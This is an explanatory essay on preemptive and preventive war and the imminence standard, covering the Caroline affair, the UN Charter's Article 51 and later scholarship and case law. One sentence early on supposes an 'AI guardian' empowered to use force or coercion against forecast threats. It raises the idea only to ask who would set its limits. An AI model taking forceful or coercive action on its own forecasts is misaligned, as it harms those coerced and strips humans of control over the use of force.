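# Preventive and preemptive war and the imminence standard in international law

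## What separates preemptive from preventive war?

In both preemptive and preventive war, a state uses force first and justifies it as protection against an attack that has not happened. International law forbids states to make war on each other but lets them defend themselves, and lawyers disagree about how early that defence may begin. Two invented cases illustrate the disagreement.

In a preemptive war, a state strikes first because it believes that an attack on it is about to begin. Suppose a government learns that a neighbour has massed its army at the border, fuelled its tanks and brought up bridging equipment. Intercepted orders set the crossing for dawn, so the government bombs the columns at midnight.

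In a preventive war, a state strikes first against a threat that may mature later, when no attack is about to begin. Suppose a rival is building a weapon, and the government's analysts estimate that in about five years it will let the rival win any war between the two countries. No troops have moved and nobody has ordered an attack. The government bombs the weapons plant anyway, because doing so later will be harder or impossible.

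### Capability, intent and commitment

Both governments would say that they faced a threat, but people use that word for three different things. Capability is the means to do harm. Intent is the wish or plan to use those means. Commitment is a decision to attack that forces are already carrying out, with orders issued and units moving on them.

A state or group can have the capability to attack without the intent, or the intent without the capability, and it can have both without deciding to attack. France has nuclear missiles that could destroy British cities, but Britain does not plan around the danger because France has no intent to attack. A militant group may swear to destroy a state but have nothing heavier than rifles. A government may have both the weapons and the wish to attack for decades but never decide to do so, because it expects to lose more than it would gain.

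Capability, intent and commitment also differ in how outsiders can detect them. Analysts can count tanks in satellite images, but they have to infer intent from speeches, doctrine, past behaviour and spies' reports, and intent can change with a change of government. Commitment has visible signs, such as ammunition moving forward or ships leaving port, but they appear only shortly before an attack, and some look the same when an army is on exercise or bluffing.

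Preemptive war relies on all three. The army at the border would not be enough by itself, since governments also mass troops to frighten a neighbour into concessions. The orders to attack at dawn show that this is not a bluff. In *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, the law scholar Ashley Deeks (2015) cites a similar example from Ian Brownlie, who otherwise read the right of self-defence narrowly. Brownlie allowed that a state might intercept a hostile fleet on the high seas if the fleet was nearing that state's waters and the government that sent it had announced that it meant to attack.

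Preventive war relies on an adversary's capability, which often does not exist yet, and a guess about its intent. The Royal Australian Air Force similarly defines a preventive strike as one that keeps an adversary from acquiring a means of attack, and a pre-emptive strike as one that responds to a clearly imminent danger. In a preventive war, there is no evidence that the adversary has committed to attacking. Spies cannot report a decision that nobody has made, and the people who would make it in five years may not be in office yet.

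The case for a preventive war also depends on more predictions than the case for a preemptive one. The rival must finish the weapon, the weapon must work as feared, the rival's leaders must then want to use it, and nothing else (a treaty, a deterrent, a coup) must stop them. If an analyst gives each of these four steps a 70 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the attack is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. With these invented numbers, the attack will probably never come, even though the government is fairly confident of every step. Much of the dispute is about a separate question, whether a one-in-four chance of ruin justifies a certain war now.

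A state may start a preventive war without fearing an attack. The political scientist James Fearon modelled a state that is losing ground to a rival and showed that it can have a reason to fight now simply because the rival could demand more later, making any later settlement worse. Such a war responds only to the rival's capability, and it is hard to call it self-defence in any ordinary sense.

A war can be based on a forecast without being preventive or unlawful. Deeks points out that even a state that has just been attacked must expect another attack before it can call further force necessary. Its evidence differs from that of a state not yet attacked, because its attacker has already shown that he is willing to strike. An AI guardian, a hypothetical AI system with the power and the mandate to prevent catastrophes, including by force or coercion, would also use force based on a forecast.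 Somebody would therefore have to decide whether it may act on a rival's capability or must wait for signs that an attack is under way.

### The rules on force

*Jus ad bellum* is the law on when a state may resort to force. It is separate from the law on how armies must fight, so a state can enter a war lawfully and then commit crimes in it.

Part of this law is treaty law, which binds the states that join the treaty. The most important treaty is the United Nations Charter of 1945. The rest of the law is customary international law, which is unwritten and consists of what states do in the belief that the law requires or permits it.

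In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, considered how the UN Charter and customary law fit together. Nicaragua had sued the United States over, among other things, its support for the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The Court could not apply the Charter because the United States had accepted its jurisdiction with a reservation about multilateral treaties. American lawyers argued that this ruled out all of Nicaragua's claims, since the Charter had absorbed the older customary rules on force. The Court disagreed, holding that custom continues to exist alongside a treaty even where their content is identical, and that on the use of force their content is not quite identical.

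The judges also explained that a customary rule can exist if states generally comply with it and departures are generally treated as breaches, not as signs of a new rule. A government that seems to break a rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception within it confirms the rule. Lawyers therefore study what governments say after striking first almost as closely as the strikes themselves.

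Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bars members from using or threatening force against any state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Customary international law contains the same basic ban. The Charter makes two exceptions.

The UN Security Council may lawfully authorise force long before any attack. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and a threat is enough. Article 42 then allows it to turn to armed force if it finds that sanctions and similar measures have failed or would fail. Such a decision needs nine votes from the Council's 15 members, with none of the five permanent members voting against. Article 2(5) also refers to states against which the UN is taking "preventive or enforcement action". Deeks calls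 the Council's power to authorise preventive force uncontroverted. The dispute over preventive war is about states that act without the Council.

The other exception is self-defence. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves the "inherent right" of states to defend themselves, alone or together, "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers dispute whether those words allow a state to act before an attack. A state that uses this right must immediately report to the Security Council, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace.

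The Charter does not define "armed attack". In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice reserved the term for the gravest uses of force. Sending regular troops across a border can qualify, and so can sending armed bands to use force on a comparable scale. A mere frontier incident does not qualify, and neither does supplying weapons to another country's rebels.

A state that claims self-defence must also meet conditions that the Charter does not spell out. Necessity is the requirement that no measure short of force would avert the attack. Proportionality is the requirement that the force not exceed what averting the attack needs. Both come from custom, and *The Use of Pre-emptive and Preventive Force in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) quotes the Court's finding that they apply equally under Article 51. (Proportionality has a second meaning in the law on how armies must fight, where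 it compares the civilian harm from a particular strike with the military gain. The two are easy to mix up.)

Lawyers who accept that a state may use force before it is attacked also require imminence, meaning that the attack must be about to happen. The classic wording comes from Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State who demanded a necessity "instant, overwhelming" after British forces destroyed the steamboat Caroline in 1837. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice expressly took no view on whether a state may lawfully respond to an imminent attack, because neither side had raised the issue.

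The government with an army on its border can probably meet these conditions. With the invasion only hours away, there is no time for sanctions and little time for the Security Council to meet. Bombing the columns and the bridges would not exceed the force needed to stop the invasion, but marching on the neighbour's capital would, unless there were a further reason for it.

The government with the five-year problem would struggle to meet each condition. It has years to try inspections, sanctions, a treaty or a deterrent of its own, and it can hardly show in advance that all of them would fail. Proportionality is also a problem. Bombing one plant may only delay the weapon, since the rival can build another deeper underground. If removing the danger for good would require occupying the whole country, then a limit of "what averting the attack needs" hardly restricts the force used. As long as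 imminence means nearness in time, a preventive war fails that condition by definition.

Deeks judged in 2015 that only a minority still held that a state must be attacked before it may respond, and that only a minority considered preventive self-defence lawful. Most of the debate concerns positions between these two.

### How usage varies

The US National Security Strategy of 2002 is the most consequential example of these words being used differently. In its chapter on weapons of mass destruction, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us*, the Bush administration said that the United States would "act preemptively" if necessary, and defended anticipatory action "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". It acknowledged that lawyers had often made preemption depend on an imminent threat, usually a visible mobilisation, and proposed adapting the idea of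 imminence to enemies who could strike with concealed weapons and without warning.

Most scholars would call a war on those terms preventive. Within three months, O'Hanlon and Rice (2002) pointed out in *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* that preemption against an imminent attack had long been legally acceptable, and that the administration was broadening the word to cover preventive war as well. Using an accepted term for a disputed practice helped the administration make its case.

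The Pentagon's dictionary defined preemption narrowly. CORECON's *Wars of preemption*, a research project's background study on Russia's justifications for invading Ukraine, quotes the 2009 edition, in which a preemptive attack requires "incontrovertible evidence" that an enemy attack is imminent. The Defense Department defined a preventive war as one that a state begins in the belief that conflict is inevitable though not imminent, and that delay would add to the risk. Taken literally, "incontrovertible" means that an attack based on a mistaken belief in an imminent threat would not count as preemptive.

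Some writers use "anticipatory self-defence" for any defensive force before an attack, others only for force that meets the conditions in the Caroline letters. Deeks uses the narrower sense and places it at one end of a scale, where the state is virtually certain that an attack is coming and of when, where and by whom. She places preventive self-defence at the other end, where the state lacks that certainty. Between them she places "pre-emptive" self-defence, which is force against a particular course of action that will shortly turn into an attack. An example is a strike on a storage site when there is concrete intelligence that its owner is about to hand nuclear weapons to a terrorist group. A strike based on a general worry that the owner might do so someday would be preventive.

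| Usage | Attack about to begin | Attack taking shape, somewhat further off | Threat with no known time or place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeks | anticipatory | pre-emptive | preventive |
| White House | preemptive | preemptive | preemptive |
| O'Hanlon and Rice | preemptive | no separate word | preventive |
| From here on | preemptive | no separate word | preventive |

From here on, preemptive war means the first use of force against an attack that the striking state believes is about to begin, even if that belief is false. Preventive war means the first use of force against a threat that may mature later, when no attack is about to begin. Anticipatory self-defence is the legal term for defensive force used before an imminent armed attack has begun. A government that fights a preemptive war will usually claim anticipatory self-defence, but the claim can fail, for instance because the government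 bombed far more than it needed to. Imminence means nearness in time unless qualified. The cases in the middle column have no separate term because the dispute over them is about how far "about to begin" can stretch.

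## What did the Caroline correspondence require?

Daniel Webster's demand for an "instant, overwhelming" necessity arose from a dispute on the Canadian border. In December 1837, loyal militia in Upper Canada, now southern Ontario, put down a short rebellion against British colonial rule. Some of the rebels fled to New York State, where they found sympathy, volunteers and weapons. On 16 December they and their American recruits occupied Navy Island, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River above the falls. By the end of the month several hundred men held the island and were firing cannon at people on the Canadian shore.

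The Caroline was an American steamer that carried men and supplies to the island from Schlosser, a landing on the New York bank. Colonel Allan McNab, the local British commander, decided to destroy her. On the night of 29 December, Commander Andrew Drew of the Royal Navy led several boatloads of volunteers across the river. They boarded the steamer at the Schlosser wharf, drove everyone off, set her on fire and let her drift downstream. In many accounts she went over Niagara Falls, and the reported number of dead varies. According to Watt (1931), in *The case of Alexander McLeod*, she sank a mile or two above the falls, and there is proof of only one death, that of Amos Durfee, an American.

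The United States protested within days and formally asked for redress in May 1838. Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary, promised to consider the request but left it unanswered for more than three years. On 12 November 1840, New York officers arrested Alexander McLeod, a Canadian deputy sheriff, and charged him with murder and arson over the raid. Watt found that McLeod had been five or six miles away at the time. When a judge granted him bail, a crowd aimed a cannon at his cell to prevent his release. Palmerston told Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, to leave the city if New York executed McLeod.

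McLeod's arrest forced the two governments to argue about the law. Fox demanded his release on the ground that British authorities had ordered the raid as a public act, and that a foreign court could not punish a man for obeying his government. Webster, who became Secretary of State in March 1841, accepted this. But if the raid was Britain's act, then Britain had to justify it. (New York tried McLeod anyway, and a jury acquitted him that October after twenty minutes.)

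### The letter of 24 April 1841

*The Diplomatic and Official Papers of Daniel Webster, While Secretary of State* (1848) contains both sides of the argument. Webster began his letter to Fox by conceding that nations, like individuals, have a right of self-defence, and that its extent depends on the circumstances of each case. But he required "a clear and absolute necessity" for a government to rely on that right to commit hostile acts inside the territory of "a power at peace".

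He also put the burden of proof on Britain, as the side that had used force. Britain had to show a "necessity of self-defense, instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means ...", and that its men had done nothing unreasonable or excessive in the raid.

"Instant" describes the necessity, not the attack, and the word "imminent" does not appear in the formula. A government would therefore have to show that it needed force at the moment it used it, not that it expected to need force next month or next year.

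"Overwhelming" describes the strength of the need. A strike that was only prudent, or that only improved a government's military position, would not meet this requirement. Webster did not say how to measure the need, but his phrase "clear and absolute" suggests a danger so serious that a government could not reasonably have held back.

Webster's phrase "no choice of means" required Britain to prove that nothing milder would have worked. Britain had to show, for example, that warning the people on the Caroline was impracticable or would have been useless, and that seizing and holding the vessel would not have been enough. Britain therefore had to rule out lesser force as well as peaceful measures.

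The phrase "no moment for deliberation" concerns time. Webster illustrated it on a scale of hours, saying Britain had to show that its men could not have waited for daylight.

Webster argued that even if an emergency had allowed British forces to enter American territory, they could do nothing excessive there. Necessity was their only justification, so they had to keep their actions "clearly within it". He asked Britain to explain why they had not tried to separate the innocent from the guilty, why they had attacked unarmed men in their sleep, and why they had sent a burning boat towards the falls without caring who might still be aboard. Lawyers now call this requirement proportionality.

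Webster did not expect Britain to succeed. His government, he wrote, could not believe that a necessity for all this had existed.

### Ashburton's reply

In 1842 a new British government sent Lord Ashburton to settle this and several larger disputes, including the border of Maine. In his letter of 28 July, he accepted Webster's principles, agreeing that states must respect each other's territory and that only a "strong, overpowering necessity" could suspend that duty, for the shortest possible time and within the narrowest limits. He disputed only how the principles applied to the facts.

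Ashburton described a man who stands on ground you have no right to enter and strikes at you with a weapon long enough to reach you. He asked how long you must wait for somebody with the authority to stop the man. Ashburton argued that Canada had been in the position of the person under attack. Cannon were firing on its people and its protests had achieved nothing, so its commander had no reason to expect help from any American official.

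Ashburton also conceded that the raid had violated American territory and regretted that Britain had not offered an explanation and apology at once. He added that it was "neither easy nor safe" to define the limits of a plea of necessity, although the correspondence became the source of a legal definition.

Webster replied on 6 August that the two governments agreed on the principles and differed only on whether the facts of the Caroline met them. President Tyler was content with Britain's assurances and would let the complaint drop. The exchange therefore ended without a ruling on whether the raid had met the agreed test.

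### Did the raid meet the test?

Britain had a good argument that its need was instant. The men on Navy Island had already invaded British territory and opened fire, and the Caroline was bringing them more men and arms. Palmerston finally sent a full defence of the raid in August 1841, which the U.S. Senate printed in 1843. He argued that taking the steamer would cut off these supplies and leave the band without its means of crossing to the mainland. But the Caroline was tied up for the night when Drew reached her, and she was not about to land anyone before morning.

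The need is harder to call overwhelming. Several hundred men with twelve guns could kill people along the river. But Ashburton wrote that the militia had quickly suppressed the rising on the mainland, and he did not explain why one more day's cargo would have put the province in serious danger.

Britain could show that one alternative to the attack, asking for American help, had failed. Ashburton cited a US government attorney's report that an American militia regiment on a nearby island had watched the band fire and had not tried to interfere. But the raiders' own plan weakens Britain's case, because they had set out to capture the Caroline at Navy Island, which was British territory, and the ship would probably have returned there. Waiting for it might have let another load of supplies through, but would have avoided an attack on American soil.

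Britain's case was weakest on deliberation. Ashburton argued that Drew discovered the steamer's real position only when he rounded the point of the island, and so had to decide on the spot whether to go on. Even if that is true, McNab had already watched the steamer at work, chosen to destroy her and sent out an expedition by night. *Raising the Caroline*, by the law professor Timothy Kearley, gives a version that is worse for Britain, in which McNab decided to attack even though the steamer had already gone back to the American side. Any urgency Drew faced came from rowing up to the ship in the dark, and it does not show that Britain could not wait until morning.

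The charge of excess is easier to answer. Palmerston claimed that the British attacked by surprise at night to reduce the killing on both sides. By his account, they meant to tow the Caroline to the Canadian shore, but the current was too strong, so they burned her after checking that nobody was left on board. The Americans counted 33 people on the steamer, so a single proven death fits this account fairly well. But the Americans also claimed that many of those people were there only because they could not find a bed in town, which Palmerston doubted. An attack on sleeping travellers in a neutral port would need more justification than an attack on a crew of gunrunners.

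The evidence suggests that the raid failed Webster's test. Britain was responding to a real attack, but it could probably have waited a day and responded on its own side of the river.

### From diplomatic letter to legal test

Kearley argues that until the UN Charter era, writers on international law applied Webster's formula only to cases like the Caroline, in which a state used force in peacetime on the territory of a country that was unable or unwilling to stop raiders from operating there. The two best-known accounts of the incident are in John Bassett Moore's *Digest of International Law* (1906) and a 1938 article by the British lawyer Robert Jennings.

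At the Nuremberg trial of the Nazi leaders, defence lawyers argued that Germany had invaded Norway in April 1940 to forestall an Allied landing. In its 1946 judgment, the International Military Tribunal judged the invasion by Webster's formula, which it quoted from Moore's digest as the test for preventive action in foreign territory.

The plea had some factual basis. Britain and France did plan to mine Norwegian waters and occupy Norwegian ports, and the defence relied on captured documents that described these plans. But the judges found that Germany had prepared its invasion well before the Allied plans took shape, and had done so to gain bases for attacking Britain and France. The German officers who planned the invasion were not trying to stop an imminent landing. At most they hoped to prevent an Allied occupation at some future date, and the judges held that this was not enough. A government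 therefore could not justify an attack by citing enemy plans it discovered only afterwards.

The Tribunal also rejected the argument that Germany alone could decide whether its action was necessary. The judges reasoned that the law could be enforced only if someone else could examine a claim of self-defence. Webster had required a government to prove its case to the country it had wronged, whereas the Nuremberg defendants had to prove theirs to a court that could sentence them to death.

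Norway, like the United States in the Caroline affair, was neutral, and Germany's complaint was about what others might do with Norwegian territory. The Nuremberg Tribunal therefore did not have to decide whether the strict Caroline test also protects a state that is itself preparing to attack.

The 1992 edition of *Oppenheim's International Law*, a standard treatise, traced the basic elements of self-defence in general to the Caroline incident. By then, Kearley writes, many scholars were applying Webster's sentence to every use of force in self-defence, even in response to an attack that had already happened.

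The International Court of Justice has relied on necessity and proportionality in similar cases. The University of Cambridge's *A Return to the Caroline Correspondence, 1838–1842* (2017), a lecture handout, sets extracts from its judgments beside Webster's letter. In the Nicaragua case, the Court found that American action to protect El Salvador was unnecessary because it began months after the Salvadoran government had repelled the rebel offensive. The Oil Platforms case of 2003 concerned American attacks on Iranian platforms in the Gulf. The United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines and attacks on shipping, but there was no evidence that it had complained about military activity on the platforms. The Court counted this against the claim that attacking them was necessary. Webster had likewise asked whether the British tried remonstrance first. However, the Court does not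 repeat his words "instant" or "overwhelming" in these extracts.

### Doubts about the precedent

International law did not ban war in 1841. A government could lawfully start one for almost any reason, and it needed to plead self-defence mainly to excuse force used while the two countries remained at peace. In March 1841, Webster wrote in an instruction to the US Attorney General that the raid might justify reprisals "or even general war" if the American government so decided. He assumed that the United States could answer a night raid on one steamer with full-scale war, even though he required Britain to show an extreme emergency to justify the raid itself.

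If a small raid needed so strong an excuse when war was legal, one could argue that a preventive invasion should need at least as strong an excuse now that war is illegal. But Webster was not trying to write a rule on when states may go to war, so his words may be a poor guide to one. Lawyers still dispute whether any right to strike first survived the UN Charter of 1945.

Private raiders had attacked Canada in 1837, and Webster maintained that the United States had done its duty as a neutral. A strict test makes sense when the country that suffers the strike has done nothing wrong, but a government that has massed its army on the border has a weaker claim to the same protection. Kearley also points out that the formula gives absurd results when applied to a state defending its own soil. A country whose uninhabited territory had been invaded might have to let the invader stay, because the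 need to fight back would be neither instant nor overwhelming. This is a good reason not to apply Webster's words to every case of self-defence, but a weaker reason to abandon them where no attack has yet happened, since the striking state might be attacking someone who would never have attacked it.

Lawyers take their classic test for using force before an attack from the Caroline incident, but in that incident the attacks had already begun. The armed group on Navy Island had invaded Canada and was still shooting. The British acted to prevent further attacks, but they did not have to guess whether their enemies were willing to fight.

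Britain pleaded both self-defence and self-preservation, an older and much looser idea under which a state could do whatever its survival seemed to require. Jennings thought the letters had helped to separate the two. The American army lawyer Thomas Oakley, in *Through the Looking Glass* (2020), quotes him as crediting the Caroline with turning self-defence "from a political excuse to a legal doctrine". In Jennings's view, an unlimited right of self-preservation would have made almost any violence by a state appear legal, and the condition of necessity limited that right. Webster still described self-defence as necessary for the "preservation" of nations, so he did not fully abandon the older language.

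### Is the test about necessity or imminence?

Oakley wrote his article after American forces killed the Iranian general Qassim Soleimani near Baghdad airport in January 2020. President Trump said Soleimani had been plotting imminent attacks, while the US letter to the UN cited an escalating series of attacks by Iran. Much of the debate that followed was about whether the threat had been imminent. Oakley argued that Webster's test was about necessity, with imminence as only one factor, and that the debate had focused on the wrong question.

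Oakley argued that an attack may be imminent without making force necessary, as when a border skirmish threatens nothing important. Force may also be necessary before an attack is imminent, if a government that waits will lose its ability to stop the attack. He therefore restated the test as three conditions. Somebody must threaten or carry out an armed attack or measures tantamount to one. Alternatives to force must have failed or be impracticable. And the state must have reliable intelligence that force is "presently required to protect national security interests".

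The letter's wording supports part of Oakley's argument, since Webster asked whether the need was instant and did not separately ask whether an attack was imminent. Oakley's reading of the test can also rule out a war. In 2018 John Bolton, soon to be Trump's national security adviser, claimed that an American first strike on North Korea would meet Webster's test. Oakley replied that the United States plainly had a choice of means, because diplomacy had since led to high-level talks.

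The condition on alternatives is the closest of the three to Webster's letter and even uses his word "impracticable". The condition on armed attack has no counterpart in his formula, and Oakley takes it from the UN Charter and the Nicaragua judgment. It could make the test stricter, but he interprets it broadly. In *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a research centre at West Point, he argues that a state building weapons of enormous destructive power, with the intent and capability to use them, has in effect committed itself to a course of action and so begins to meet the condition. However, a state can commit itself to building a weapon without committing itself to firing it.

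The condition on intelligence differs most from Webster's standard. "Presently required" is a fair modern rendering of "instant", but "national security interests" covers far more than self-defence, and nothing in the condition corresponds to "overwhelming". Governments have security interests in shipping lanes, allies and the price of oil, and few of these would have met Webster's test of "a clear and absolute necessity".

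Oakley omits the requirement that there be "no moment for deliberation". In 2020 he acknowledged that the language of the Caroline letter requires asking whether there was a moment to deliberate, but he did not include the question in his three conditions. The omission matters more in the 2026 version, where he argues that force may be necessary in a "last chance" scenario, before a rival becomes too strong to attack. A government in that position may have deliberated for years while studying the rival's programme, negotiating over it and planning the strike.

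Oakley could answer that deliberation has to end at some point, and that no time is left on the last day before the window closes. But then a government could meet the condition simply by putting off its decision until that day. This reading also fits poorly with Webster's letter, in which he wanted to know why the British had not waited for sunrise. Even Ashburton, who was defending the raid, did not claim that much freedom. He argued that Drew had no time to deliberate because Drew found the steamer in an unexpected place, and he accepted that a state could override another's territorial rights only while an "overruling necessity" continued.

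Oakley takes seriously the worry that a test without imminence would lead to more wars. He replies that a government willing to invent a necessity could just as easily invent an imminent attack, and that states must report to the Security Council when they use force in self-defence. The first reply is partly right, since no wording can stop a government from lying. But a false claim about an attack due this week is easier to expose than a false claim about a rival's strength in five years. The duty to report helps less, because states report only after they have used force.

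In the letters, as Oakley argues, Webster tested the need for force and did not treat imminence as a separate requirement. But Oakley is wrong to treat time as optional, because Webster's definition of necessity included it. Whether a last window of opportunity should count as imminence today is a wider dispute, but nothing Webster or Ashburton wrote settles it in favour of striking years before an expected attack.

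## Does the UN Charter permit force before an attack?

Since the UN Charter was adopted in 1945, a century after Webster and Ashburton wrote, the argument over striking first has centred on two phrases in Article 51. Lawyers who think a state must wait for the attack rely on the condition "if an armed attack occurs", while those who think it may act sooner rely on the description of self-defence as an "inherent right".

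### The restrictive reading

In 1947 the jurist Josef Kunz wrote that an imminent attack "does not suffice" to justify self-defense under Article 51. Lubell (2014), in *The Problem of Imminence in an Uncertain World*, quotes this view as typical of the restrictive side. Deeks lists Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup among those who agreed with Kunz.

Their case starts with the Charter's wording. Articles 2(4) and 39 cover mere threats, but for self-defence the drafters chose the narrower term "armed attack". The Israeli jurist Yoram Dinstein, as summarised in a study published by Japan's Ministry of Defense, considers this choice deliberate. He finds it hard to believe that the drafters made an armed attack the trigger for self-defence but also meant to allow preemptive force, which is much easier to abuse. The American delegation's minutes from the 1945 San Francisco conference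 support him, recording that one delegate, Harold Stassen, told his colleagues the limit was intentional. But these were the private minutes of one delegation among fifty, so they are weak evidence of what the other governments thought they were signing.

Lawyers also tend to read exceptions to a general ban narrowly, since a wide exception can defeat the purpose of the ban. Nolte and Randelzhofer (2012), in *Article 51*, a chapter of a standard commentary on the Charter, explain why the restrictive side sees that danger in allowing force before an attack. There are usually no objective criteria for measuring imminence, so the state that fears an attack would have to judge its own case. Deeks mentions another risk, which is that if two rivals may each strike first when they expect an attack, each has a reason to act before the other's preemptive strike.

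Finally, the Charter makes the Security Council responsible for dealing with threats, and it expects states to tolerate a good deal in the meantime. According to Nolte and Randelzhofer, a state that suffers a use of force too minor to count as an armed attack may fight back on its own territory but may not send forces across the border. It would be odd to let a government bomb its neighbour because of alarming intelligence alone when one whose border guards had come under fire could not cross the border. As a partial answer, Lubell suggests allowing anticipatory self-defence only against attacks much graver than a border incident.

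The best reply to the restrictive reading is that it would protect the aggressor's first blow, which might be fatal. Humphrey Waldock, a British jurist who later became president of the International Court of Justice, made this argument in 1952. Nolte and Randelzhofer accept a version of it, although they reject most attempts to widen Article 51. They concede that the Caroline test is hardly compatible with the article's wording, but they argue that when an attack would do irreversible damage unless stopped beforehand, a very narrow right to act early serves the Charter's purpose of limiting force. They would require the state that strikes first to meet a heavy burden of proof by presenting credible evidence to the Security Council and the General Assembly.

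The other arguments also have replies. *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, an article on attacks by armed groups, argues that self-defence is a separate rule, not an exception to Article 2(4), so it would not have to be read narrowly as exceptions usually are. This gives little support to a state that wants to act early, because the same article ties the right to an armed attack "as a factual occurrence". The reply about the Security Council is stronger. A permanent member can veto action against itself or an ally, and even Dinstein, in *Computer Network Attacks and Self-Defense*, writes that the Council's record inspires little confidence.

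### The older right

Article 51 opens with "Nothing in the present Charter shall impair", which suggests that the drafters were protecting a right states already had. Derek Bowett, a British international lawyer, argued in 1958 that this older right included action against an imminent danger and that the Charter had left it intact. Lawyers who share his view read "if an armed attack occurs" as describing the most obvious case of self-defence without excluding others.

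Before Article 51 called self-defence an "inherent" right in 1945, the United States had declared it "inherent in every sovereign state" in a diplomatic note during negotiations over the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, a treaty renouncing war. Linnan (1990), in *Self-Defense, Necessity and U.N. Collective Security*, notes that the Pact itself did not mention self-defence because its parties had reserved the right in notes like this one. *Self-Defence as a Justification for War* traces Article 51 to middle-sized states at San Francisco that were unwilling to give up their inherent right. Deeks notes that those who read Article 51 as preserving an earlier right also cite the Nuremberg and Tokyo tribunals, which both relied on the Caroline test, as evidence that before 1945 states had a right to act before being attacked.

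But the American note of 1928 also supports the restrictive side, because it describes the right as one of defending territory "from attack or invasion", which is close to the wording of 1945. Brownlie argued that the relevant custom was state practice between the world wars, when states were already restricting the use of force, and not that of the 1840s. The word "inherent" may also have had a more modest purpose. Nolte and Randelzhofer report the prevailing view that it simply recognises that non-member states also have the right, and that UN members may help them if they are attacked.

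A more serious problem is that the old right was very broad. Linnan recalls that the United States once pleaded "self-defense" to justify interfering with foreign ships hunting seals in the Bering Sea, because they threatened American seal herds. If Article 51 preserved everything governments called self-defence before 1945, it preserved that too. Nolte and Randelzhofer note that lawyers have used this reading to defend using force to protect citizens, property and even economic interests abroad. Bowett's side can answer that it wants to keep only the right to meet an imminent attack. But it then needs a reason to keep that part of the old custom and drop the rest, and the word "inherent" does not provide one.

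Linnan himself argued for a compromise in which a restrictive version of the customary right survives under Article 51. In 1990, he thought this position was uncontroversial among British and American lawyers but probably a minority view worldwide.

Even this reading requires an imminent attack. When the Security Council debated Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Israeli representative quoted Waldock in support of anticipatory action. According to Lubell, the Iraqi representative replied that the quotation had left out Waldock's condition that the attack be imminent.

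The restrictive view fits the Charter's wording better. It gives "if an armed attack occurs" a function, and it can explain "inherent" without reviving the nineteenth-century rules on self-defence. Its weakness is that few governments would obey it with bombers on the way. In his theory of self-defence, Dinstein tries to deal with that case without abandoning the text.

### Interceptive self-defence

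Dinstein accepts that only an armed attack triggers self-defence, but he argues that an attack can begin before anyone opens fire. His simplest case is an army that crosses a remote stretch of border and then halts. Even if the invaded state takes some time to notice, and its soldiers fire first when sent to remove the intruders, the state that crossed the border has still carried out an armed attack.

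He then considers attacks that have not yet reached the border. If American planes had shot down the Japanese aircraft over the high seas on their way to Pearl Harbor in December 1941, he thinks Japan would still have been responsible for an armed attack. He says the same kind of question arises when a missile site has locked its radar on to a target. His test is whether "the die has been cast", judged by a reasonable reading of the information available at the time. Threats alone are not enough. It must be obvious to any unbiased observer that an attack is starting or about to start.

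Dinstein calls this interceptive self-defence and distinguishes it from anticipatory self-defence, which he rejects. He also applies it to intrusions into computer networks. A state that discovers an intrusion before anyone is harmed or anything is destroyed may treat it as the start of an armed attack only if the state can plausibly see the intrusion as the first step of an attack that is now inevitable.

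The Japanese fleet that launched the aircraft is a harder case than the aircraft. It sailed in late November with orders to turn back if the talks in Washington succeeded. An American admiral who found its carriers in the middle of the Pacific, heading towards Hawaii, would have had good reason to fear an attack. But Japan could still have recalled the ships, so the attack was not yet irrevocable. Brownlie's hostile fleet, approaching a state's waters after its government has announced an attack, raises the same difficulty.

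Lubell objects that Dinstein's theory must describe either a response to an attack already under way or anticipatory self-defence. A rocket in flight that nobody can call back is part of an attack that has already begun, and Article 51 plainly allows a state to shoot it down. Troops moving towards the border can still stop, so using force against them is anticipatory self-defence. In his book on the subject, Dinstein writes of "an apparently irreversible course of action", and Lubell points out that the word "apparently" raises the same questions about prediction as anticipatory self-defence does.

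Lubell is right that interceptive self-defence is not a separate category. The term still usefully describes the narrowest kind of anticipatory self-defence, because a state invoking it must point to something the enemy has done, such as launching aircraft or sending a fleet to sea, and not only to the enemy's suspected intentions. A weapons programme that may be finished in five years would not qualify, whatever the enemy's intentions.

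### What the International Court of Justice has decided

The International Court of Justice has never ruled on whether a state may respond to an imminent attack, and it expressly left the question open in paragraph 194 of its Nicaragua judgment. In the next paragraph, the Court wrote that a state may exercise individual self-defence only after "having been the victim of an armed attack". Lawyers who argue that the Charter forbids force before an attack cite this sentence, but the judges had just set imminent attacks aside and were discussing whether Nicaragua's conduct was serious enough to count as an armed attack.

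The Nicaragua judgment is a stronger objection to Bowett's argument. The Court held that the customary right of self-defence, like the right in Article 51, depends on an armed attack. If custom contains the same condition, the word "inherent" cannot be used to avoid it. After this judgment, a lawyer defending early action does better to argue, as Dinstein does and Waldock does in some passages, that an armed attack may begin before the first shot.

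In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, the Court required the United States to prove that Iran had carried out an armed attack on it (para. 57). The United States had attacked Iranian oil platforms after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker in 1987 and a mine damaged an American warship in 1988, but the Court found the evidence insufficient for both incidents. It also held that the requirement of necessity is "strict and objective" and leaves governments no "measure of discretion" (quoted in Nolte and Randelzhofer). If a state must prove who hit its ships, it should have to prove at least as much about an attack that has not yet happened.

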